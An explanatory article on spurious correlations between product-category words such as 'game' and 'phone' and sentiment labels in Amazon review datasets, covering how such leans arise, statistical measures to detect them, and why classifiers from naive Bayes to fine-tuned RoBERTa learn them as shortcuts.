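# Spurious word-frequency correlations in product-review sentiment data

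## How product words become tied to sentiment labels

Sentiment classification automatically sorts texts by the opinion they express, most often into positive and negative. The program that does the sorting, a sentiment classifier, learns from labeled examples. Product reviews are a convenient source of these examples because customers attach star ratings to what they write, so nobody has to label each text by hand.

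Reviews also contain category words, which name a type of product or a topic and express no opinion by themselves. In one widely used dataset, the word "game" appears almost only in negative reviews, and "phone" mostly in positive ones. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat "game" as a sign of a negative review and then misclassify positive reviews of games.

### From star ratings to labels

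People who build review datasets usually start from a large existing collection. A common choice is McAuley's *Amazon product data*, which has 143.7 million Amazon reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, with ratings, text and helpfulness votes, plus the category, brand and price of the products. UCSD's copy of the description lists 142.8 million reviews, or 83.68 million without duplicates. The duplicates arise mainly because Amazon merges the reviews of near-identical products, such as the VHS and DVD versions of one film.

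Researchers then convert the star ratings into sentiment labels. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey of systems that rewrite text in another style, describes a rule that labels reviews rated above 3 stars positive and those rated below 3 negative, and discards those with exactly 3 as neutral. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) split Amazon reviews at the same point, into those with 1 or 2 stars and those with 4 or 5.

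Some builders also split the reviews into sentences. If each sentence inherits the label of its review, a sentence like "I bought this game for my son's birthday" from a one-star review can become a negative example. It contains no opinion, so a classifier can only learn to associate the label with words like "game" and "birthday". Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) probably had this problem in *Style Transfer in Text*. Their classifier reached 98.8% accuracy at telling the titles of scientific papers from news headlines, but only 84.8% at telling positive from negative Amazon text, and they suspected that some of the sentences had no clear sentiment.

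Finally, the builder pools categories such as books, phones, games and kitchenware into one file, often without recording which category each text came from.

Ordinary training then adjusts the classifier to minimize its average error over all these examples. This favors any word that helps predict the label, whatever the reason. In the sentence "this game is excellent", replacing "excellent" with "terrible" reverses the opinion, while replacing "game" with "kettle" does not change it. "Excellent" is a genuine word, meaning one that expresses the sentiment. If "game" nevertheless correlates with a label in the training data, it is a spurious word, and a rule such as "game means negative" is a shortcut.

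A shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time because builders normally test a classifier on a randomly held-out part of the dataset, which has the same lopsided categories as the rest. Such test data are in distribution. Test data are out of distribution when their correlations differ from those in training, as when a shop with well-liked games adopts a classifier whose training reviews of games were mostly complaints. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes each source of data, such as formal book reviews or informal tweets, as an environment with its own joint distribution of texts and labels. Ordinary training relies on the environment of use matching the pooled training data. When it doesn't match, the shortcut stops working and the classifier loses the accuracy it gained from it.

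### Three routes from category to label

A customer forms an opinion before writing a review, so the sentiment is a cause of the text. Veitch and colleagues call prediction in this setting anti-causal because the classifier infers a cause, the sentiment, from its effect, the text. They write *Y* for the label, *X* for the text and *Z* for anything that should not affect the prediction, which here is the kind of product. *Z* also affects the text, since a person who reviews a game will probably write "game". The category word is therefore a proxy for *Z*, and it helps to predict *Y* when *Y* and *Z* are correlated.

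Veitch and colleagues name two mechanisms that can make a feature, such as a product word, correlate with a sentiment label even though neither causes the other. The two may share a common cause, or the correlation may come from how examples were selected. Grunenwald and colleagues adopt these terms and add a third case, in which the label itself produces the feature.

In the label-generated route, a reviewer's sentiment affects which words they use. If satisfied buyers tend to write about what they did with a product ("we played all weekend"), while disappointed buyers name the thing they want to be rid of ("this game goes straight back to the shop"), then dissatisfaction makes the word "game" more likely, though the word itself is neutral. Grunenwald and colleagues built an artificial version of this route from Amazon book reviews, where the label was whether readers had found the review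 helpful. They inserted "moon" or "sun" before common function words such as "the" and "of", and made the choice agree with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and 0% in the out-of-distribution test data.

A common cause, or confounder, is something outside the text that affects both the label and the word. The type of product can be a confounder because it determines which noun the reviewer uses and, if a category contains many poorly made goods, also lowers the ratings. The type of customer can be another. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing. "Book" would then be associated with positive labels even if the books were no better made than the clothes.

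A correlation of this origin can change without any customer changing an opinion, because it depends on the mix of products. If *u* stands for the common cause and the word has no tie to the label except through it, then

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \sum_u P(\text{positive} \mid u)\,P(u \mid \text{word}).$$

A dataset might contain 900 reviews of music players, 80% of them positive, and 100 reviews of DVD players, 40% of them positive. Half the reviews of each kind contain the word "player". Of the 500 reviews with that word, 360 + 20 = 380 are positive, or 76%, so a classifier will reasonably treat "player" as a mildly good sign. If the shop later sells mostly DVD players, and the dataset has 900 reviews of them and 100 of music players, then 40 + 180 = 220 of the 500 reviews with "player" are positive, or 44%, and the word becomes a bad sign. Veitch and colleagues mention this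 kind of change with books, which are rare in training and common when the model is used.

Selection can create the correlation without any such influence, because the builder of the dataset chooses what goes in. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies attract that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high scores in the dataset, whatever audiences think of horror in general. A builder of a product dataset could create a similar correlation by taking the negative reviews from a file about games and the positive ones from a file about phones. The word "game" would then appear mostly in negative reviews, even if every review were authentic and every label correct.

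Veitch and colleagues deliberately produced such a link in one of their experiments. They selected a subset of Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewellery reviews in which the product's "Clothing" tag and the review's sentiment had a chosen degree of dependence. They did not change the text of any training review.

Some words fit none of these routes because the opinion they express depends on the product category. "Addictive" is praise for a game but criticism of a painkiller. Veitch and colleagues treat such words separately, as the part of the text that both sentiment (*Y*) and category (*Z*) influence. A classifier that ignores the category loses some information about what these words mean.

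How a correlation arises determines how long it lasts. A correlation that comes from selection disappears when the classifier is applied to unselected reviews. One that comes from a common cause lasts until the mix of products or buyers changes. A label-generated word stays informative as long as reviewers keep the same writing habits. All three produce the same pattern in a table of word counts, with many occurrences under one label and few under the other, so telling them apart requires knowing how the dataset was produced.

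### The Amazon sentence dataset

*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) used a dataset of single sentences from Amazon reviews, for which that history is hard to recover. *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (2022) lists 277,228 positive and 277,769 negative sentences for training. The survey *Text Style Transfer* lists 278,713 and 279,284 because it includes the sentences that Li and colleagues set aside for development and testing. The two labels are almost perfectly balanced overall, but that does not guarantee balance within any one category.

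Li and colleagues used a classifier to score systems that rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. On the Amazon data, the classifier's scores did not track human ratings. Li and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found that some product genres had mostly positive or mostly negative reviews. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) later reported in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* that the word "game", for example, occurs 58 times in the positive training sentences and 7,548 times in the negative ones.

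The files give little indication of whether Amazon's customers really disliked games that much or whether the imbalance arose when someone assembled the data. Li and colleagues distribute one file per label, with one sentence per line and no star rating, product or category. They cite *Ups and Downs* (He and McAuley, 2016) as the source of the sentences, but that paper is about recommending clothes. He and McAuley deliberately modelled purchases rather than star ratings, and they were not concerned with sentiment labels. The citation presumably refers to the Amazon collection behind their work, since Fu and colleagues cite the same paper for a collection of 142.8 million reviews.

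Li and colleagues do not describe how the half a million sentences were chosen from that collection. Fu and colleagues give a little more detail about their own, earlier Amazon set. They "randomly" selected 400,000 positive and 400,000 negative reviews, dropped sentences of more than 20 words and replaced every number with the marker NUM. Li and colleagues print an example sentence with the same marker, so their data may come from Fu and colleagues' set or from a shared source, but neither group says so. Fu and colleagues also refer to 400,000 reviews per label in one place and 400,000 sentences in another, and they do not explain whether every category had the same chance of being selected.

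The sampling matters because a truly random draw within each label would clear the builder of suspicion. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an occurrence of "game" is negative are

$$\frac{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{game})}{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{game})} = \frac{P(\text{game} \mid \text{neg})}{P(\text{game} \mid \text{pos})} \times \frac{P(\text{neg})}{P(\text{pos})}.$$

Drawing equal numbers of positive and negative sentences changes only the last factor. The factor before it, how much more often the word appears in negative sentences than in positive ones, does not change except by chance. A random draw can therefore balance the labels without creating a spurious link between games and negative sentiment.

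The same formula makes such a draw implausible here. With label totals this close to equal, the middle factor is about 130 by Liu and colleagues' counts. If the full collection had four positive sentences for every negative one, the odds would be about 32 to 1, and some 97% of all occurrences of "game" on Amazon would have to be in negative reviews. Game reviews are unlikely to have been that negative over eighteen years. Some kind of selection, perhaps accidental, looks like the better explanation. For example, UCSD offers one copy of the collection sorted by product, and anyone who took a long stretch of such a file could have picked up thousands of complaints about a handful of bad games.

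This is an inference from the size of the imbalance, and no published account of the sampling confirms it. Li, Fu, Liu and their colleagues also don't report how Amazon customers rated video games overall. The collection has separate files for each category, some containing only ratings, so it would be easy to compare the share of 1- and 2-star ratings among games with the share among all other products. That comparison would show how much of the imbalance existed before anyone built a dataset from the collection. *Amazon Reviews 2023*, a newer version of the collection, is less suitable for this comparison because it also covers products and buyers that Li and colleagues' sentences cannot have come from.

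## Counting the words that lean towards one label

Screening a dataset for spurious words starts with counting how often each word appears under each label. In the Amazon training sentences, as already mentioned, "game" appears 58 times in positive sentences and 7,548 times in negative ones. Liu and colleagues also counted "phone", which appears 8,947 times in positive sentences and 2,742 times in negative ones, so its lean is weaker but based on more occurrences. Several measures combine the two counts into a single score, and they flag different words for attention.

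### Measures of lean

The simplest measure is the bias ratio, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under its majority label. It is 99.2% for "game" (7,548 of 7,606 occurrences) and 76.5% for "phone" (8,947 of 11,689). A word with no lean would have a bias ratio of about 50% because the dataset has almost as many positive sentences as negative ones.

Li and colleagues use a smoothed frequency ratio. If $c_y(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ appears under label $y$, and $y'$ is the other label, the ratio is

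$$s(w,y) = \frac{c_y(w) + \lambda}{c_{y'}(w) + \lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, prevents division by zero when a word never appears under the other label. The ratio for "game" is 7,549/59, or about 128, in the negative direction. The ratio for "phone" is 8,948/2,743, or about 3.3, in the positive direction.

The logarithm of this ratio is the log odds, which is 4.85 for "game" and 1.18 for "phone" with natural logarithms. The logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so a word with a log odds of 1.18 towards positive has −1.18 towards negative. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) use a slightly different version to compare the vocabularies of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. They calculate a word's odds against all other words on each side, which corrects for one party talking more than the other. The two sides of the Amazon data are nearly equal in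 size, so the correction should change little there.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among a word's occurrences with how common it is overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid w)}{P(y)}.$$

With balanced labels, $P(y)$ is one half and PMI cannot exceed 1 bit. "Game" reaches 0.99 and "phone" 0.61.

None of these measures says directly whether a lean could be an accident. For that purpose Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic,

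$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of the word's occurrences under the label, $p_0$ is the share expected without any lean, and $n$ is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Against a baseline of 50%, "game" lies about 86 such deviations from neutral and "phone" about 57.

This calculation treats each occurrence as an independent text, which is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues report word frequencies, so a sentence that uses "game" twice adds two to the count. Sentences from the same review also tend to share a topic and a label. If occurrences came in groups of four that always shared a label, the effective $n$ would be a quarter as large and the z-statistic for "game" would fall from 86 to 43. That makes no practical difference for "game", but it could for a word near the threshold.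 Counting a word at most once per sentence removes the repeats. Correcting for sentences from the same review would require knowing which review each one came from, and the Amazon files don't include that.

The baseline should also reflect the balance of labels in the data. Liu and colleagues' Yelp training data has 266,000 positive sentences and 177,000 negative ones, so about 60% of a neutral word's occurrences should be in positive sentences. Against a 50% baseline, a word as common as "phone" with exactly that split would get a z-statistic of about 22, although it leans towards neither label. The frequency ratio has the same problem, because its neutral value in this data is 1.5, not 1.

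### Why the rankings differ

The table adds a hypothetical word that appears once in the dataset. The last row gives another z-score, from Monroe and colleagues, which divides the log odds by its standard error. All scores are for the word's majority label.

| Measure | "game" | "phone" | A word seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias ratio | 99.2% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Smoothed frequency ratio | 128 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
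| Log odds | 4.85 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| PMI (bits) | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| z-statistic against 50% | 86 | 57 | 1.0 |
| z-score of the log odds | 37 | 54 | 0.6 |

The bias ratio and PMI ignore how often a word occurs, so the word seen once ranks above "game". Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict PMI ranking puts such words first, and that earlier researchers had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated PMI between words and topics in Amazon shoe reviews. Their ten highest-scoring words for the topic "size" include "small" and "sizing", but also the odd-looking "9m", "8w" and "7-75".

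Smoothing helps only somewhat with words seen once or twice. Monroe and colleagues added a small constant to their word counts from Senate speeches on abortion, but obscure words still dominated the list, including the stems of "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". A minimum count has a similar weakness, because the most extreme words tend to be those just above the minimum. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, required at least 100 occurrences when they adjusted their training data for thousands of words at once. This is a reasonable way to keep the list manageable, but chance can still skew the results for a word with 100 occurrences much more than for one with 10,000.

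The z-statistic has the opposite bias. It grows with the square root of $n$, so a very common word can score highly even if it barely leans towards one label. A word that occurs 400,000 times, 51% of them in positive reviews, would have a frequency ratio of 1.04 but a z-statistic of almost 13. Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The two words with the highest z-statistics for the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

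Serrano and colleagues excluded such function words, known as stop words, from their list of suspect words for this reason. Monroe and colleagues object that stop words cause trouble because they are frequent, and that deleting them just moves other frequent words up the list. Excluding stop words can also remove words that matter, such as "her" in a debate about abortion. In sentiment data, the most obvious loss would be "not".

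The last row of the table reverses the order of "game" and "phone". Gardner and colleagues' denominator depends only on the baseline and the total number of occurrences. Monroe and colleagues' standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_y(w)} + \frac{1}{c_{y'}(w)}},$$

which depends mostly on the smaller count. There are only 58 positive occurrences of "game", so its log odds is less precisely known than that of "phone", which has 2,742 on its rarer side. But less precisely known does not mean smaller. A 95% interval for the frequency ratio runs from about 100 to 170 for "game" and from 3.1 to 3.4 for "phone".

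The lower end of that interval seems more useful than either z-score for deciding which words to inspect first. It ranks "game" far above "phone", and it gives a word with five negative occurrences and no positive ones a value below 1, which means the word has no convincing lean. Monroe and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method with a similar effect. They add imaginary occurrences of each word in proportion to how common it is overall, which pulls every score towards neutral unless there is strong evidence of a lean.

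Counting single words can also miss a topic whose vocabulary is spread over many words. "Console", "controller" and "joystick" might each be too rare to stand out even if nearly every sentence about gaming were negative. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by asking ChatGPT whether each review mentioned a given topic, keeping only the answers on which two runs agreed. On restaurant reviews with human labels for the topic "service", ChatGPT's answers were 90.4% accurate. In 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and topic, most texts on the topic were positive, with marked imbalances for "food" in Yelp, "music" in film reviews and "style" in shoe reviews. As with single words, these shares need to be compared with the share of positive texts in the whole dataset.

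### Testing a whole vocabulary

A screen tests thousands of words, so some will lean towards one label by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. At a significance level of 1%, about 280 would pass even if none had a real lean. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold for a single word becomes 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a z-statistic of about 5.

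With that threshold, the bias ratio a word needs in a two-label dataset is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

A word with 100 occurrences needs 75% of them to share a label, while one as common as "phone" needs only 52.3%. A word with fewer than 25 occurrences can never pass, even if all of them have the same label. This minimum is partly due to the formula's normal approximation, which works poorly for small counts. Under an exact calculation, a word could pass with 22 occurrences if all of them had the same label.

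Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, which is stricter than a screen usually needs. Someone who will look through the flagged words by hand can tolerate a few mistakes, provided that they make up a small part of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this expected share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

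$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the first $k$ words. With 28,000 words and $\alpha$ at 5%, a list of 1,000 words is acceptable if the thousandth p-value is at most 0.0018. Bonferroni at the same level would require 0.0000018 of every word.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine this correction with a second test on fresh data. Their candidates are short programs that check a text for a pattern, such as whether it contains any of several words. They apply Fisher's exact test, which does not need the normal approximation, and correct the results with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. A pattern must also match at least 5 texts and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, so a tiny lean cannot pass just because the sample is large. Patterns that meet these criteria must then pass again on the 30% of texts that they held out. In one part of a dataset of human preferences between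 chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates was significant.

The second test matters because a screen picks out the words that look most extreme, some only by luck. Suppose 10,000 neutral phrases each occur five times. The chance that all five occurrences share a label is 1 in 16, so about 625 phrases will appear with only one label. If each occurs five more times in held-out data, only about 20 of the 625 will again appear only with that same label.

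Replication of this kind removes luck but not a fault in how someone built the dataset, because a random split gives both parts the same fault. More data from the same source doesn't help either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a collector discards texts that contain a certain word and have a certain label with probability $r$, and draws a replacement each time. If the word is neutral to begin with, the share of its occurrences under the other label becomes

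$$P(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{2-r},$$

however large the dataset grows. The lean of "game" is what one would get by discarding 99.2% of its positive occurrences, and that of "phone" by discarding 69% of its negative ones. Nobody needs to have done this deliberately, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the result. A larger sample just makes the lean easier to detect. When they repeated their count on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the test.

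### A rule that would delete "game"

Li and colleagues built rewriting systems that first use word counts to find and delete the phrases that carry the original sentiment. A phrase of up to four words counts as sentiment-bearing if its smoothed frequency ratio exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for Amazon at 5.5 after inspecting the resulting phrases and tuning slightly on development data.

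By Liu and colleagues' counts, the ratio for "game" is more than twenty times this threshold, so the rule would mark the word as an expression of negative sentiment. Even the threshold of 15 that Li and colleagues chose for Yelp would still mark it. "Phone", at 3.3, would stay in the sentence as ordinary content. For a frequent word, a ratio of 5.5 amounts to a bias ratio of about 85%, and the rule uses nothing else to distinguish category words from opinions. Rare phrases can also pass, since five occurrences under one label and none under the other give a ratio of 6. All 625 phrases that lean towards one label by chance in the example above would therefore pass.

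This is a calculation, and the published outputs don't confirm that the systems deleted "game". Given a sentence about the "worst game" a reviewer had come across, both of Li and colleagues' neural systems wrote "best game". A simpler template-filling system produced a sentence without "game". The outputs don't show whether the neural systems kept the word or deleted it and then restored it.

Li and colleagues also compared the rule with human behavior by paying people to reverse the sentiment of the test sentences and checking which words they changed. People changed 72% of the words that the rule had marked as sentiment-bearing in Yelp, but only 54% in Amazon. This gap could come from wrongly marked category words or from Amazon's lower threshold, which marks more words of every kind. They looked into individual disagreements only for Yelp, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation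 is correct.

### The test set leans the same way

The Amazon test set has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences. Liu and colleagues found "game" 0 times in the positive sentences and 10 times in the negative ones, and "phone" 20 times in the positive sentences and 6 times in the negative ones. This is close to what a random split should give. In the training data, "game" appears about once per 4,800 positive sentences, so 500 positive sentences should contain it 0.1 times on average.

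A classifier that used the rule "game means negative" would therefore be right on all ten occurrences. The rule "phone means positive" would be right on 20 of 26 (77%), almost exactly its success rate in training, so ordinary held-out accuracy cannot reveal either shortcut.

SNLI has the same problem. Serrano and colleagues count 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" that are labeled "contradiction" and 13 that aren't, and they note that the word predicts the label almost perfectly in the test data too. To find out whether a model has learned these correlations, they compare its accuracy on test examples where a word appears with its usual label to its accuracy on those where it appears with an unusual one. The Amazon test set has no examples of "game" with an unusual label, so someone would have to find or write positive sentences about games to make this comparison.

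### What counting cannot show

A word can lean strongly towards one label without being spurious. When Ravuru and Srivastava screened film reviews, all ten patterns they selected consisted of opinion words. One pattern matches reviews containing "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and 82% of those reviews were positive. "Phone" has a similar lean, at 76.5%, and "game" leans more than either. Gardner and colleagues regard even the correlation of "amazing" with positive reviews as spurious, but they base that conclusion on an argument about language, not on the counts. No threshold on any of these measures would separate the opinion words from the names of products.

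The counts also don't show whether a trained model uses a word. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs, so the counts were the same for both. They then edited the suspicious patterns out of some examples to see whether the predictions changed. Three of the ten patterns, including one with an odds ratio of 8, affected BERT but had no reliable effect on RoBERTa.

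## How a classifier comes to rely on a product word

The simplest text classifiers work directly from word counts, so a word that is more frequent in training reviews with one label pushes predictions toward that label. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains the standard example, naive Bayes. It ignores word order, multiplies the overall probability of each label by the probability of each word under that label, and picks the label with the higher result.

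### Adding up the words

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. With two labels, the log odds that a text is positive are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{neg}\mid\text{text})} = \log\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})} + \sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{pos})}{P(w\mid\text{neg})},$$

where $P(w\mid\text{pos})$ is the share of all the words in the positive training texts that are $w$. Each word adds the log of its frequency ratio, whatever the other words in the text are.

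For the sentence "this game is great", the first term is close to zero because the labels in the Amazon training data are almost balanced. If the positive and negative sentences also contain about the same number of words in total, "game" adds ln(58/7,548), or about −4.87. If "great" is five times as common in positive text, it adds 1.61, and if "this" and "is" are neutral, they add nothing. The sum is then −3.26, so the odds of a positive label are 0.038 to 1, a probability of about 4%.

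A second word as favorable as "great" would raise the probability to 16%, a third to 49% and a fourth to 83%. "Phone" does less harm because it adds only 1.18 to the log-odds. If "terrible" is five times as common in negative text, "this phone is terrible" has a 39% chance of being positive, compared with 17% without "phone". The predicted label is still correct, but with much lower confidence.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a word expresses an opinion. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example uses five short film reviews as training data, and one of the two positive ones is "the most fun film of the summer". "Fun", "film" and "summer" each occur once in the positive reviews and never in the negative ones, so all three get the same weight.

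Naive Bayes also treats words as independent once the label is known, which can exaggerate the effect of a topic. If "console" occurs mainly in sentences that also contain "game", it provides little new information, but the classifier still adds its full weight. A sentence that contains "game" twice gets −9.74. Jurafsky and Martin note that counting each word at most once per text often improves sentiment classification. This removes the extra weight from repeating "game", but the classifier would still add the full weight of "console".

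Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which models how each label produces its texts, whereas a discriminative classifier only learns to tell the labels apart. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on film-review sentences that they had rewritten in two styles. In the most biased version of the training data, 90% of the positive sentences were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones were in mock-Shakespearean English. The test sentences had randomly assigned styles. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, a generative classifier based on the language model GPT-2 was almost always wrong, while a discriminative one based on BERT was right about 27% of the time.

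GPT-2 and BERT differ in other ways too, but Kasa and colleagues found the same ordering with small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data. They argue that this happens because a generative classifier has to account for everything in the text, including its style, whereas a discriminative one can ignore whatever it doesn't need. Even so, 27% is well below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so the discriminative classifier also relied heavily on style.

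### Why logistic regression keeps the word

Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, adds up one weight per word, as naive Bayes does, but learns all the weights together. It could in principle give "game" a weight of zero and base its predictions on opinion words, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression classifier to sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" and "animated" received large positive weights, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, received a more negative weight than "failure".

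The way the weights change during training explains much of this. If $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and $p_i$ is the classifier's current probability that the text is positive, each step changes the weight of word $w$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i:\,w \in \text{text}_i} (y_i - p_i).$$

All weights start at zero, so every $p_i$ is initially one half. If each occurrence counts as a separate sentence, the sum for "game" is (58 − 7,548)/2 = −3,745. For an opinion word such as "unplayable" that occurs 40 times, always in negative sentences, the sum is only −20. The first steps therefore give the common product word a large weight but barely change the weights of the rarer opinion words.

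The weight stops changing when the sum reaches zero, which happens when the average predicted probability for sentences with "game" equals the share of those sentences that are actually positive, 0.8%. Other words can also bring the average down to that level, so if every complaint about a game also contained a word like "terrible" or "broken", the weight of "game" could later shrink again.

But many of these sentences express no opinion, and for them the category word can lower the training error considerably. Logistic regression minimizes log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose that none of the 7,606 sentences with "game" contained any other useful word. Predicting a 50% chance of a positive label for each would give a loss of 0.69 per sentence, or about 5,270 in total. Predicting 0.8% would give a loss of 4.88 for each of the 58 positive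 sentences but only 0.008 for each negative one, or about 340 in total. The total would be much lower even though all 58 positive sentences would be misclassified. The actual reduction is smaller because some of these sentences do contain opinions.

One existing explanation for shortcuts, which Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) describe in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, is that the genuine features only partly predict the label, so a classifier must also use the spurious ones to maximize accuracy. This explanation probably accounts for much of the problem in the Amazon data.

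### When the genuine words would be enough

A classifier might still rely on a product word even if every sentence contained an opinion word. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which the genuine features fully determine the label and a linear classifier can use them, and found two reasons why ordinary training can still produce a shortcut.

One reason a classifier comes to rely on a product word lies in the early steps of training. Nagarajan and colleagues analyze a spurious feature that takes one of two opposite values in every example. If it agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the examples, the first steps change its weight in proportion to $2q-1$, which is zero at 50% and 0.8 at 90%. Later steps could undo this, but by then the classifier gets most examples right and the errors that drive learning are small. In their analysis, the influence of the spurious feature relative to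 the genuine ones falls as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so going from a thousand units of time to a million would only halve it.

One experiment with neural networks used two copies of each image, one with a spurious mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that contradicted it. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although duplication added no new images, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the mark.

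The other reason is the size of the weights. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent (the usual way to adjust weights step by step) tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every example by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger training sets need larger weights, and they suspect this is because larger sets contain more rare or difficult examples. If the classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority of examples, it needs the genuine features only for the exceptions, so their weights can be smaller. For "game", that would mean 58 sentences instead of 7,606.

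Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a classifier can rely on an unreliable feature even when a perfect one is available. Their artificial data has one feature that always equals the label, one that agrees with it 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy dropped below 40% on data where the unreliable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier had used that feature for most of the training examples and memorized the noise in the others.

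Puli and colleagues made the unreliable feature ten times as large as the perfect one, and their proof requires it to be large enough. This difference in size does not carry over directly to word counts, where one "game" and one "excellent" both enter as 1. The nearest equivalent in reviews is perhaps that nearly all game reviews contain the word "game", while reviewers express the same opinion in hundreds of different ways.

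Neural networks can also learn combinations of words. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative, so neither the adjective nor the "not" determines the sentiment alone. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a small network for which the correct label depends on two inputs in this way, while a third input usually agrees with it.

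They proved that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. Once this makes the network confident about the majority of examples, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the XOR rule stays suppressed. Their main theorem covers an extreme case where the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn XOR if the third input were absent.

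LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well when the share of exceptions stays constant, which is closer to the situation of "phone". The network still keeps the shortcut, and different parts of the network handle the two. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the order of learning in another simplified model, provided the spurious feature is frequent and stronger than the genuine one.

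### How "movie" became a neighbor of "disappointing"

Modern sentiment classifiers usually start from a language model that has already learned much about words from unlabeled text. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to this knowledge when fine-tuning data contains a spurious word.

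They drew 50,000 training reviews from a large set of Amazon reviews and filtered them so that every remaining review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Both words are common, and the language model RoBERTa initially represents them in similar ways. Chew and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered reviews and compared each word's surroundings before and after:

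1. They give the model a single word, with only the usual markers for the start and end of a text around it.
2. They average the output of the model's last layer, which yields a list of numbers (a vector) representing the word.
3. They do the same for each of the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary.
4. They rank the entries by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The highest-ranked entries are the word's nearest neighbors.

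The table shows some of the neighbors. "Spielberg" comes from SST-2, a separate set of film reviews in which the lean was already present.

| Word and its lean | Neighbors before fine-tuning | Neighbors after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "movie", 100% negative | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| "book", 100% positive | store, library, cook | perfect, benefited, remarkable |
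| "spielberg", 92% positive | spiegel, goldberg, iceberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |

Neighbors such as "cook" for "book" and "iceberg" for "spielberg" suggest that spelling has some influence on the initial vectors, so these vectors are only a rough guide to meaning. Even so, fine-tuning clearly moves the two product words and the director's name close to words that express an opinion.

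To put a number on the change, Chew and colleagues define a spurious score. They take a word's $K$ nearest neighbors before and after fine-tuning and ask a reference classifier, $f^*$, how likely each neighbor is to be positive. The score is the average change:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(N_i^{\text{before}})-f^*(N_i^{\text{after}})\right|.$$

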